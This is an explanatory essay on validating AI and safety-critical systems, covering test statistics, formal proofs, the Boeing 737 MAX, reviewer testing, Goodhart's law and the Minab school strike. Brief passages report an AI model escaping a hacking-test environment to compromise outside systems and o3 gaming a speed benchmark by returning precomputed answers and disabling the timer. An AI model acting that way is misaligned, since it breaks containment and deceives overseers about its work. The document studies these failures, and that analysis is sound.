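Hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted some of the faulty scores, but only after the software had begun showing them for real families. Design-stage validation aims to find such faults before anyone relies on the output. It usually starts with a statement of requirements and a hazard analysis, continues with tests on data and a trial run, and ends with an outside review and a gradual release. Testers can learn a great deal this way, but they learn least about very rare failures and the people who are supposed to catch them.

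### From requirements to staged release

The provider and the deployer first write down what the system is for and where it will run. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, calls this a context-of-use statement. The statement lists the users, the permitted data, the decisions that the output will influence, the actions the system must never take, and the designers' assumptions about human oversight. The welfare agency might write that its fraud score is for claimants with monthly pay records, and that a caseworker will read every reply within ten days. Writing this down exposes gaps while they are easy to fix, but the statement may still be wrong. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will stay within its planned conditions. It cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white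 truck crossing the highway against a bright sky.

Hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong and how bad it would be. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes several methods that aircraft makers use. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways a function can fail and rate the severity of each. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they start from one broken part and trace its consequences. In a fault tree, they start from a disaster and trace everything that could cause it. An analyst at the welfare agency could use the second method to trace a late payslip to a wrong suspension, or use a fault tree to trace a wrong suspension back to late payslips, duplicate records and an unread letter. The severity ratings determine how much protection the designers must add, so a mistaken rating weakens all the later work. Hazard analysis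 also covers only the failures that somebody thinks of.

The next step is to test the system on unseen data, meaning past cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use to build it. These tests expose a model that has merely memorised its examples. Developers should not also use these cases to choose between versions, because if they try twenty and release the top scorer, part of its lead is luck. Testers should also break the results down by group, because good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for claimants with irregular pay. For a system that forecasts recruitment to clinical trials, Burugupalli and colleagues add tests on later periods, tests on missing or conflicting data, and repeated runs of the same case, since an agent may act differently each time. Testing on old records cannot show whether a system is right about claimants the agency never investigated, because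 the agency does not know what an investigation would have found.

Testing an agent can cause harm. Burugupalli and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and compromised systems at the company Hugging Face. They conclude that an organisation should also validate the test environment, including its network routes and passwords.

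In a shadow run, the system receives live cases and the organisation records its outputs without acting on them. The agency would learn whether tax records arrive on time and in the expected format, whether the software produces 40 flags a day or 400, and where the software and the present procedure disagree. It would not learn how claimants respond to the letters, because it would not send any, or how caseworkers act when they see a score of 83. If the agency lets caseworkers see the scores, their decisions may start to follow them, which would spoil the comparison with the present procedure.

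Independent reviewers can spot assumptions that the design team no longer notices. Some laws require a formal version of this review, called conformity assessment, before a system can be put on the market. The quality of a review depends on the reviewers' access, time and independence. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions, shows how a review can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own staff. The panel did not object to delegation itself, but it found that the FAA knew too little about a crucial piece of software to judge it independently. The panel also heard reports of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

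Finally, the deployer releases the system to a few users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. Decisions have real effects for the first time at this stage, so no one can see until then whether claimants answer the letters and caseworkers read the answers. The first stage has to be small, and harm that takes a year to appear will not show up in a month. The office that volunteers to go first may also be better staffed than the rest. The deployer therefore has to keep checking samples of decisions after full release.

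### What a clean test record allows

Suppose that testers run *n* independent cases and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of *p* at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, which is very nearly 3/*n*.

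| Cases tested without a failure | Failure rate not yet ruled out | Failures in a million decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 20 | 50,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A system that has been tested on 3,000 cases without an error could still make up to 1,000 errors in a million decisions. This is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower, but the provider cannot claim a lower rate from those tests alone. The top row matters for fairness because, if only 60 of the 3,000 test cases come from people with irregular pay, the system could still have an error rate of up to 5% for that group, even with a clean result.

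The 3/*n* formula is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. Three thousand claims from one office in one month may repeat the same few situations. A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which for 3,000 cases means from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If the developers then fix the fault, the cases that the old version handled correctly are weaker evidence about the new one.

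*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car has no higher a death rate, its maker would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015.

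A car twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would still cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only about a 22% chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only putting an upper bound on it, would take 8.8 billion miles if the car were as safe as a human driver. About 96 people would have died by then, so nobody can make this measurement before release.

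The fleet sizes in the estimate by RAND, a research organisation, are now out of date, and a larger fleet would cover the distance sooner. The number of miles needed has not changed, because it depends only on the failure rate and the confidence required. The method is practical for more common failures. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match that rate. A driving test like the one people take cannot replace these miles because, as RAND pointed out, it can demonstrate basic skills but not safety performance.

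Some software has to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that such software needs. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, then by the 3/*n* rule testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find new faults, do not remove the need for excessive testing.

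Engineers also cannot solve this problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting them outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and do so independently, both fail together once in a million. But separate teams may well mishandle the same difficult inputs, in which case both versions could fail together almost as often as either fails alone. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot assume that versions fail independently. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

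### Proof in place of sampling

NASA concluded that developers of life-critical systems have no alternative to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving claims about it. In formal verification, an engineer proves that a program has a stated property in every situation the proof's assumptions allow.

The welfare agency's waiting period makes a small example. Each claimant is in one of three states, *paid*, *waiting* or *suspended*, and has a day counter. Everyone starts as *paid*. The software can change a record in only four ways:

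1. If a *paid* claimant scores 80 or more, it sends a letter, changes the state to *waiting* and sets the counter to 0.
2. At midnight, it adds 1 to the counter of every *waiting* claimant.
3. If a *waiting* claimant's counter is 10 or more, it changes the state to *suspended*.
4. If a caseworker cancels the flag, it changes the state back to *paid*.

The agency wants to know that nobody is ever *suspended* with a counter below 10. This is true at the start, when nobody is suspended. If it is true at some moment, it remains true after any rule is applied. Rules 1 and 4 leave the claimant unsuspended. Rule 2 affects only people who are waiting, and they go on waiting. Rule 3 suspends only people whose counter has reached 10, and no rule lowers the counter of somebody already suspended. The property therefore holds after any number of steps in any order, including sequences that testers could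 run the program for years without reaching.

The proof holds whether the score comes from a hand-written rule or a neural network, because it doesn't depend on how the score is produced. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the score is right. Even when the system behaves as proved, the claimant with two months' wages in one payslip scores 83 and loses her money after ten days.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings. One is that the midnight job runs once a day. If a restarted server runs it twice, the count can reach ten before ten days have passed. Another is that no other program changes the payment records. A third is that "sends a letter" means the letter reaches the claimant, when the software may only have put it in a print queue. If any of these assumptions is false, the claimant could still be short of her rent even though the theorem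 is correct.

Proofs are also hard to add after a system is built. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is tractable only when engineers design the system to suit it. For a system built around a large neural network, the practical course is often to put the most important limits into a small separate program like this one and prove properties of that program.

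### How a valid result goes out of date

A test result applies to one version of a system, used for one purpose on one population. Any of these can change, and accuracy can drift even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the fraud score wrongly flags 1% of claimants with regular pay and 10% of those without. If one claimant in twenty has irregular pay, it wrongly flags 1.45% of all claimants. If a large local employer switches to casual contracts and raises that share to 30%, the figure rises to 3.7%.

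Stale data have a similar effect. If the tax office starts sending records monthly instead of weekly, more declared incomes will differ from the records. For their forecasting agent, Burugupalli and colleagues would set limits in advance on how late or incomplete the data may be. A new use is harder to notice because nothing technical changes. For example, the agency might start using the fraud score to decide whom to visit at home, though no one has tested it for that purpose.

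Burugupalli and colleagues call for revalidation after any material change to an agent's models, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use. They would reuse earlier evidence only where the tested set-up is close enough to the present one. It is hard to decide which changes are material, and a team that revalidates after every edit will soon stop taking revalidation seriously. Burugupalli and colleagues propose testing this with a series of planned changes, some trivial and some not, to see whether assessors who don't know which is which tighten the requirements in the right cases.

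A wrong requirement differs from all of these because the system was never valid. The fraud detector that flags late payslips will keep passing its verification tests. Monitoring for drift will not expose the fault either, because performance was poor from the start and does not change. To find the fault, someone has to compare the flags with claimants' actual circumstances.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

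The Boeing 737 MAX went through most of the steps above, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by moving the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor's reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading was still high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

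Boeing's hazard assessment rated unintended activation of MCAS as a "major" failure, a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it at once with the ordinary controls and then follow a memorised procedure. Investigators found that Boeing allowed one second for recognition and three more for the reaction, according to ThePrint. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) records that, under this rating, MCAS did not need redundant features such as a second sensor. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), reporting on Indonesia's final investigation, adds that MCAS also did not need the more rigorous analysis that might have revealed its design flaws.

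Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but the test left out most of what makes a real failure confusing. The engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would and watched what the pilots did, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS by mistake. The NTSB found that on both fatal flights, the bad sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to work out which of several emergencies they were in.

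Boeing also had a warning from its own tests. In a simulator session in 2012, one pilot handled a runaway stabilizer in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked by email whether Boeing should raise the rating, assuming that not all pilots would respond quickly enough. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second finding, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report in harsh language, but on this point it quotes Boeing's own documents. One slow pilot shows that the assumption of a quick response could fail, though not how often, and was reason to run more tests.

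Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would respond proved wrong in service. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They landed safely, but according to ThePrint they needed three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and stop it, about 55 times as long as Boeing had allowed. The next crew never identified the problem, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and decided that it was no worse than a single activation.

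Boeing also expanded MCAS beyond what it had originally validated. It first designed the system for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where the system acted much more aggressively. Boeing repeated the simulator assessment after the change and kept the "major" rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety documents had not been kept up to date with the design, and that some assumptions had been carried over from an earlier aircraft without enough checking that they still applied. Because MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, the FAA board that assessed training needs lacked full information about the software.

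The panel also looked for studies to support the FAA's guidance on pilots' reaction times and found none. This is verification without validation. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, but the panel replied that compliance does not necessarily ensure safety. The safety case (the argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly) depended on pilots intervening in flight, which nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

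The NTSB recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. The international panel went further and wanted designers to remove hazards where they can, so that less depends on the pilot. A regulator outside the United States examined the entire flight control system when it reviewed the modified aircraft, and treated the pilot-aircraft interface as critical, according to the *B737 MAX Return to Service Report*.

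The 3/*n* rule supports the panel's preference because it applies to people as well as to software. If ten pilots out of ten respond in time, as many as a quarter of all pilots might still be too slow. Ruling out a share of 1% would take about 300 pilots with no slow responses. Simulator trials of that size are possible, but not trials large enough to support a claim of one failure in a million. Where the consequences are catastrophic, human intervention can add protection, but tests of people cannot justify making it the main protection.

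### Testing the review step

Human review is a control like any other, so an organisation has to show that it works. VITAL requires assessors to rate an agent's risk before they count any human review. They must then specify the review as a control, test it as part of the workflow, and only afterwards judge how much risk remains. Boeing's assessors did the opposite: they let the pilots' expected response lower the severity rating, and the lower rating excused the design from further protection.

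The starting score in VITAL is a number *A* from 1, for an agent that only retrieves text, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. Assessors multiply it by factors for how hard the agent's actions are to reverse, how hard its reasoning is to inspect and how much patients could suffer:

*R* = *A* × *M*(reversibility) × *M*(transparency) × *M*(patient impact)

The first two factors run from 1 to 1.5, and the last can reach 3. A score from 5 to just under 10 counts as moderate, from 10 to just under 20 as high, and from 20 to just under 35 as very high. Burugupalli and colleagues scored four agents, including two real systems at the drug company AstraZeneca, and then scored them again with smaller multipliers.

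| What the agent does | Score | Category | Category with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks possible sites for a clinical trial | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Analyses disease and treatment data | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 = 10 | High | Moderate |
| Forecasts recruitment and suggests remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7 | High | Moderate |
| Weighs up alternative trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4 | Very high | High |

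Three of the four agents fall one risk category when the multipliers shrink, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Burugupalli and colleagues say the values are illustrative and that each organisation should calibrate its own. They have not yet shown that the framework catches faults. They plan a 12-to-18-month trial at AstraZeneca and the research company IQVIA. It may measure how far independent assessors agree on the risk category and what share of known failure modes the tests detect.

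Their account of where in the process a person should review the work is useful even without those results. Suppose the site-ranking agent reads the trial protocol correctly and retrieves the right recruitment history, but loses the data on each hospital's current capacity when one component passes its work to the next. A manager who sees only the final list can reject an absurd choice, but this ranking looks plausible, and she cannot detect the missing data. If she approves the plan at the start instead, she has little control over what the agent does afterwards. Burugupalli and colleagues count review as effective only if the person has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues set similar conditions for any overseer.

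An organisation can test all this before release by planting errors of the kinds that its hazard analysis predicted, such as the missing capacity data, among correct cases. The people who will do the job review these cases on the real screen, at the expected workload and with every other alert that the same fault would produce. The organisation then measures the two quantities from the arithmetic of review: *d*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f*, the share of right ones that they overturn. It should decide beforehand what values are acceptable. If nobody catches a certain kind of error, the screen is probably the cause, and retraining the staff will not help.

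The test should also check whether the agent waits or carries on when a request goes unanswered. Testers can press the stop button halfway through a long task and check what the agent has already done. Where time matters, they should report the slowest responses as well as the average, since Boeing's four-second figure was accurate for only one of the two pilots in 2012.

Such a test takes more work than it first appears. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of *d* is 60%, but the plausible range is about 46% to 74%. At a realistic error rate of 2%, testers need 2,500 cases to include 50 errors, which takes 125 hours at three minutes a case. They can save time by planting errors in a larger share of cases, but reviewers who keep finding errors are probably more alert than they would be in a normal week, so the test will overstate how many errors they usually catch.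 A sensible compromise is to use a high error rate to find out which kinds of error the screen hides, and a smaller, slower trial at the normal rate to estimate how attentive reviewers will be.

Like any other test result, the result of testing reviewers applies only to the reviewers, screen, workload and version of the system that were tested. Even an update that makes the software more accurate is a reason to test the reviewers again, since their corrections may no longer outweigh their mistakes.

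## How can optimisation outpace verification?

Testing reviewers properly can take more than a hundred hours, while a provider can produce and score a thousand new versions of its software overnight. Choosing among options by a measured score, such as speed, accuracy or volume, is a form of optimisation, and verification can fall behind it for several reasons. A faster system may produce more cases than people have time to check. Choosing the option with the highest score may mean choosing one whose score is wrong. Making a process more efficient may also remove a step where people used to notice errors but which nobody had listed as a check.

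### More cases than reviewers can clear

If *k* reviewers each spend *t* hours on a case, together they clear *k*/*t* cases an hour. When *a* cases arrive each hour and *a* is greater than *k*/*t*, the backlog grows by *a* − *k*/*t* cases an hour. It stops growing only if some cases go through without review, or if the time per case falls to

*t* = *k*/*a*

Suppose the welfare agency has two caseworkers who each review fraud flags for seven hours a day and spend 20 minutes on each flag. Together they can clear 42 flags a day, so they keep up if 40 arrive. If a new data feed raises the number to 400, either the backlog grows by 358 flags a day or the caseworkers cut their time per flag to about two minutes. In that time they can read the score and the claimant's name, but they can hardly open her payslips.

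Falling review time is harder to notice than a growing backlog, because caseworkers still sign every flag. A manager who counts signatures will see a team that has become almost ten times as productive, even though the share of errors it catches may have collapsed. Approving one flag after another also tires people, but the time available for each flag would fall even if it didn't.

Reviewers come under pressure even before arrivals reach capacity, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals, an average of four cases are waiting or under review when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. An agency that cuts its review staff until nobody is ever idle should therefore expect long queues and reviewers who feel rushed.

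The best-known plan for very fast human decisions comes from the US military. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It also suggests which unit should strike a target and with which weapon. Commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems for this.

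*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. The ultimate goal, according to a passage of the report quoted by C4ISRNET, was to help a commander "process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour". *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (Defense News, 2024) put the team at 20 people or fewer. Twenty people have a combined 72,000 seconds of working time in an hour, or 72 seconds per decision. If two people must look at every decision, each gets 36 seconds.

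The figure is a goal, and no measured rate is public. The two news reports also differ on what it counts. C4ISRNET's quotation refers to tactical decisions, many of which are not lethal, such as moving a drone, while Defense News wrote of identifying and striking 1,000 targets.

In its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck targets much more slowly than that. It hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about 42 an hour, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 14 an hour. On the first day, even a team of 20 would have had almost half an hour of staff time for each target. But staff choose many targets in advance and in bursts, so this average cannot show how long anyone spent on a particular target. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total need not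 have been due to AI.

Manson found that people had less to do. In 2023 and 2024, developers showed her a decision cycle with people at six points. With Maven, computers were replacing the person at three of these, and the person at a fourth was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analysis. This is quite possible if the software saves time that people used to spend copying coordinates between systems, but less likely if they also used that time to look at what they were copying.

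### The optimiser's curse

Searching for the best option can mislead people even when they have plenty of time. Suppose a provider scores many versions of a fraud detector on a sample of old cases and keeps the top scorer. Part of that version's lead comes from happening to suit the sample, so its score probably overstates its quality. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

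The effect is easiest to calculate if all the versions are equally good, so that the winner is the luckiest. Suppose each version's luck is independent of the others' and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the winner's score then exceeds its true value by the expected maximum of *n* random draws from that curve. For a detector that is right 90% of the time, tested on 400 cases, σ is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points.

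| Equally good versions compared | Average overstatement of the winner | Winner's expected score if every version is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 92.3% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 94.9% |

After comparing 1,000 versions, the provider would report an error rate of about 5% for a detector that is wrong 10% of the time. Real versions of one model make many of the same mistakes, so their luck is not independent and the reported rate would be closer to the true one. They also usually differ in quality, so the search does find better ones. If true quality varies as much as luck does, the top scorer among 1,000 will score about 4.6σ above the average version but be only about 2.3σ better, so half of the apparent gain is luck.

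The standard remedy is to retest the selected version on cases that were not used to choose it. Luck on the first sample gives it no advantage on the second, so the second score is right on average, however many versions the provider compared.

This works only while the second sample is not used to choose a version. Suppose the winner scores only 90% on the fresh cases, so the provider tries another version on the same cases, and after ten such rounds releases the one with the best second score. The second sample has now become part of the selection, and if the versions are equally good, the overstatement is again 1.54σ. A clean test record loses its meaning in the same way. A detector that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure, so about 50 of 1,000 such detectors will have a clean record. The 3/*n* bound does not hold for a detector that the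 provider picked because its record was clean.

The provider could collect new cases for every round, but they arrive slowly. A computer can score thousands of versions overnight, while an agency that closes 40 fraud investigations a month needs ten months to gather another 400 cases with known outcomes.

### Goodhart's law

A fresh test corrects for luck, but not for a measure that is wrong in the same way every time. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Suppose the agency scores fraud detectors by how many flagged claimants stop claiming within a month. Some claimants stop because they were cheating, others because the letter frightened them. A search through thousands of detectors may well favour those that flag easily frightened people, and these detectors will score just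 as well on fresh cases.

AI systems can exploit a faulty measure without anyone planning it. In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3, when asked to make a piece of code run faster, found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that. It also disabled the function that the scoring program needed to time the run. Somebody had to read the code to find the trick. New inputs would not have exposed it, because the same scoring program would have calculated the new answers too.

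Errors in a measure can last for years if a system's own output is the main evidence that it works. Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (Artificial Bureaucracy, March 2026) gives an example from the Vietnam War. In Operation Igloo White, US forces scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and computers used the signals to predict where supply convoys would be so that aircraft could bomb them. The North Vietnamese learned to fool the sensors, for instance by playing recordings of truck engines. The US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks, but the CIA reported that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam.

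The CIA could see the problem because it had an independent estimate of the number of trucks. The number of targets struck is a similarly tempting measure in the present war. In April 2026 Manson told Hendrix that the United States had hit more than 12,000 targets in Iran without achieving its aims.

### Delay as an unlisted check

Baker's essay is mainly about what happens when an organisation shortens a process. Its subject is the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps between detecting something and destroying it, but the reasoning would apply to a welfare agency too. It runs roughly as follows:

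1. No written procedure fits every case, so somebody has to interpret the rules and notice when a case does not belong in its category.
2. People do much of this work while they compare conflicting reports, argue in meetings and wait for answers.
3. The organisation does not list this work as a check, because its authority rests on appearing to follow rules, and admitting that results depend on staff discretion would undermine it.
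4. Reformers who want a faster process start from the official steps, so the arguing and waiting look to them like wasted time.
5. When they cut that time, every official step survives, but the unlisted checking disappears.

Baker concludes that errors people used to notice now go through, in files that look as thoroughly checked as before. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has written with contempt about weekly reports and meetings held to prepare for other meetings. In Baker's view, these were when someone could point out that a category no longer fitted the case.

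Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), who are lawyers, reach a similar view in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that friction gives people room to doubt and verify, and that when software removes this friction, people are left approving its output.

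The most useful claim in the argument is that organisations do not list some of their own checks. It explains how sensible people can remove a safeguard without meaning to. The weakest claim is that people use delay for checking, since nobody is checking a file while it sits in a tray.

Baker's evidence on this point is mixed. Marc Garlasco, who ran high-value targeting at the Pentagon during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Baker blames the speed of the targeting cycle, but the intelligence was poor, and nobody knows how many of the 50 errors a slower team would have found. A study of British-led targeting shifts in the same war is better evidence because it compares slower and faster teams.

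An organisation can test the argument before it shortens its process by planting the same errors in the old and new versions and giving each version to comparable reviewers. If reviewers catch as many errors in the new version, the extra time in the old one was wasted. The test will miss errors that nobody thought to plant, which are the ones Baker worries about most, so it makes sense to base some of the planted errors on the organisation's past mistakes.

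### The school in Minab

Baker's main example is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two US Tomahawk missiles hit the school on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

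The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A barrier dividing the school from the compound and a separate school entrance were built in 2016, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Commercial satellite images suggest that the work was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the site as a Guard Corps facility.

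In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, had the Guard Corps navy high on its target list. The Minab site was entered into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

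Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times reports that it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about the site.

Counts of the dead at the Minab school differ. In March, ARY News reported that 168 students and 14 teachers had died. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Amnesty International UK's *USA/Iran* also gives 156, while Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Estimates from the spring are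 higher, such as "at least 175" in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). In March, the US government had not confirmed any toll, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, and the early figures came from Iranian officials.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike in Iran, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that it was responsible. A preliminary military review reached the same conclusion in March, and the full investigation was nearly complete months before the autumn. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. The report had still not appeared in early December.

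The latest published official findings come from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a US war crime. The mission reasoned that the school was clearly identifiable, and it saw no evidence of military use. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission judged the failure to verify the target reckless and worse than negligence. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) gives the mission's toll as more than 150, including about 120 children.

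The UN mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This complicates the explanation that an old database entry led to the strike. If the finding is right, correcting the entry might not have saved the school, because the planners had a second reason to strike, based on intelligence that also needed to be verified.

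### What is known about the data and inferred about speed

There is strong evidence that the target data were out of date. The preliminary review, the later investigation and the UN mission all found this, and anyone can buy the satellite images. It is less certain how the entry stayed wrong for so long. A former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, said in a documentary that target records went unreviewed for years, despite a rule requiring revalidation every three to five years. By the analyst's account, senior staff knew of the problem and accepted it. Woodcock and Dorsey treat this account as unproven.

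The evidence that speed caused the error is thinner. The officials interviewed by the Los Angeles Times, not only outside critics, counted the compressed timetable and an over-reliance on Maven among the causes. But no published account establishes who looked at the Minab file, for how long, or what that person would have done with more time. The claim that the rush caused the error is an inference from the general conditions of that week.

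The role of AI is also disputed. According to Klare, officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Much of the early debate was about Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Baker argues that language models only summarise documents and answer queries in Maven, while older image-recognition and data-combining software detects the targets. Klare writes that commanders can use Claude within Maven to generate and rank target lists. The two accounts conflict, but correct ranking would not have prevented the deaths if the building was wrongly labelled.

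### Data upkeep and military practice

Crootof blames the Pentagon's way of choosing targets, whether or not it uses AI. US forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. The Pentagon responded by hiring about 166 people to reduce such harm, but later eliminated their posts under Hegseth.

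This explanation accounts for the database error clearly better than Baker's does. A correct entry would have kept the school off a list of Guard Corps facilities however fast the process ran, whereas a slower process would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to check. The wrong entry also went uncorrected for about nine years, and for most of that time nobody was under pressure to pick a thousand targets in a day.

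The two explanations overlap on the staff cuts. Removing people who check for civilians is a loss of verification, but the Pentagon knew what those people were for, so this was not the kind of hidden check Baker describes. Baker's argument applies better to the hours that staff used to spend preparing target lists. The school appeared in Iranian business listings and on Google Maps, and someone assembling the file by hand might have come across it there. Crootof accepts that AI can spread bad data faster and more widely. The entry was wrong because of poor upkeep, and haste may be part of the reason nobody caught the error in the last week.

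### The Belgrade embassy strike

The same kind of error can occur without Maven. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Baker retells the case from a book by Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer in that war.

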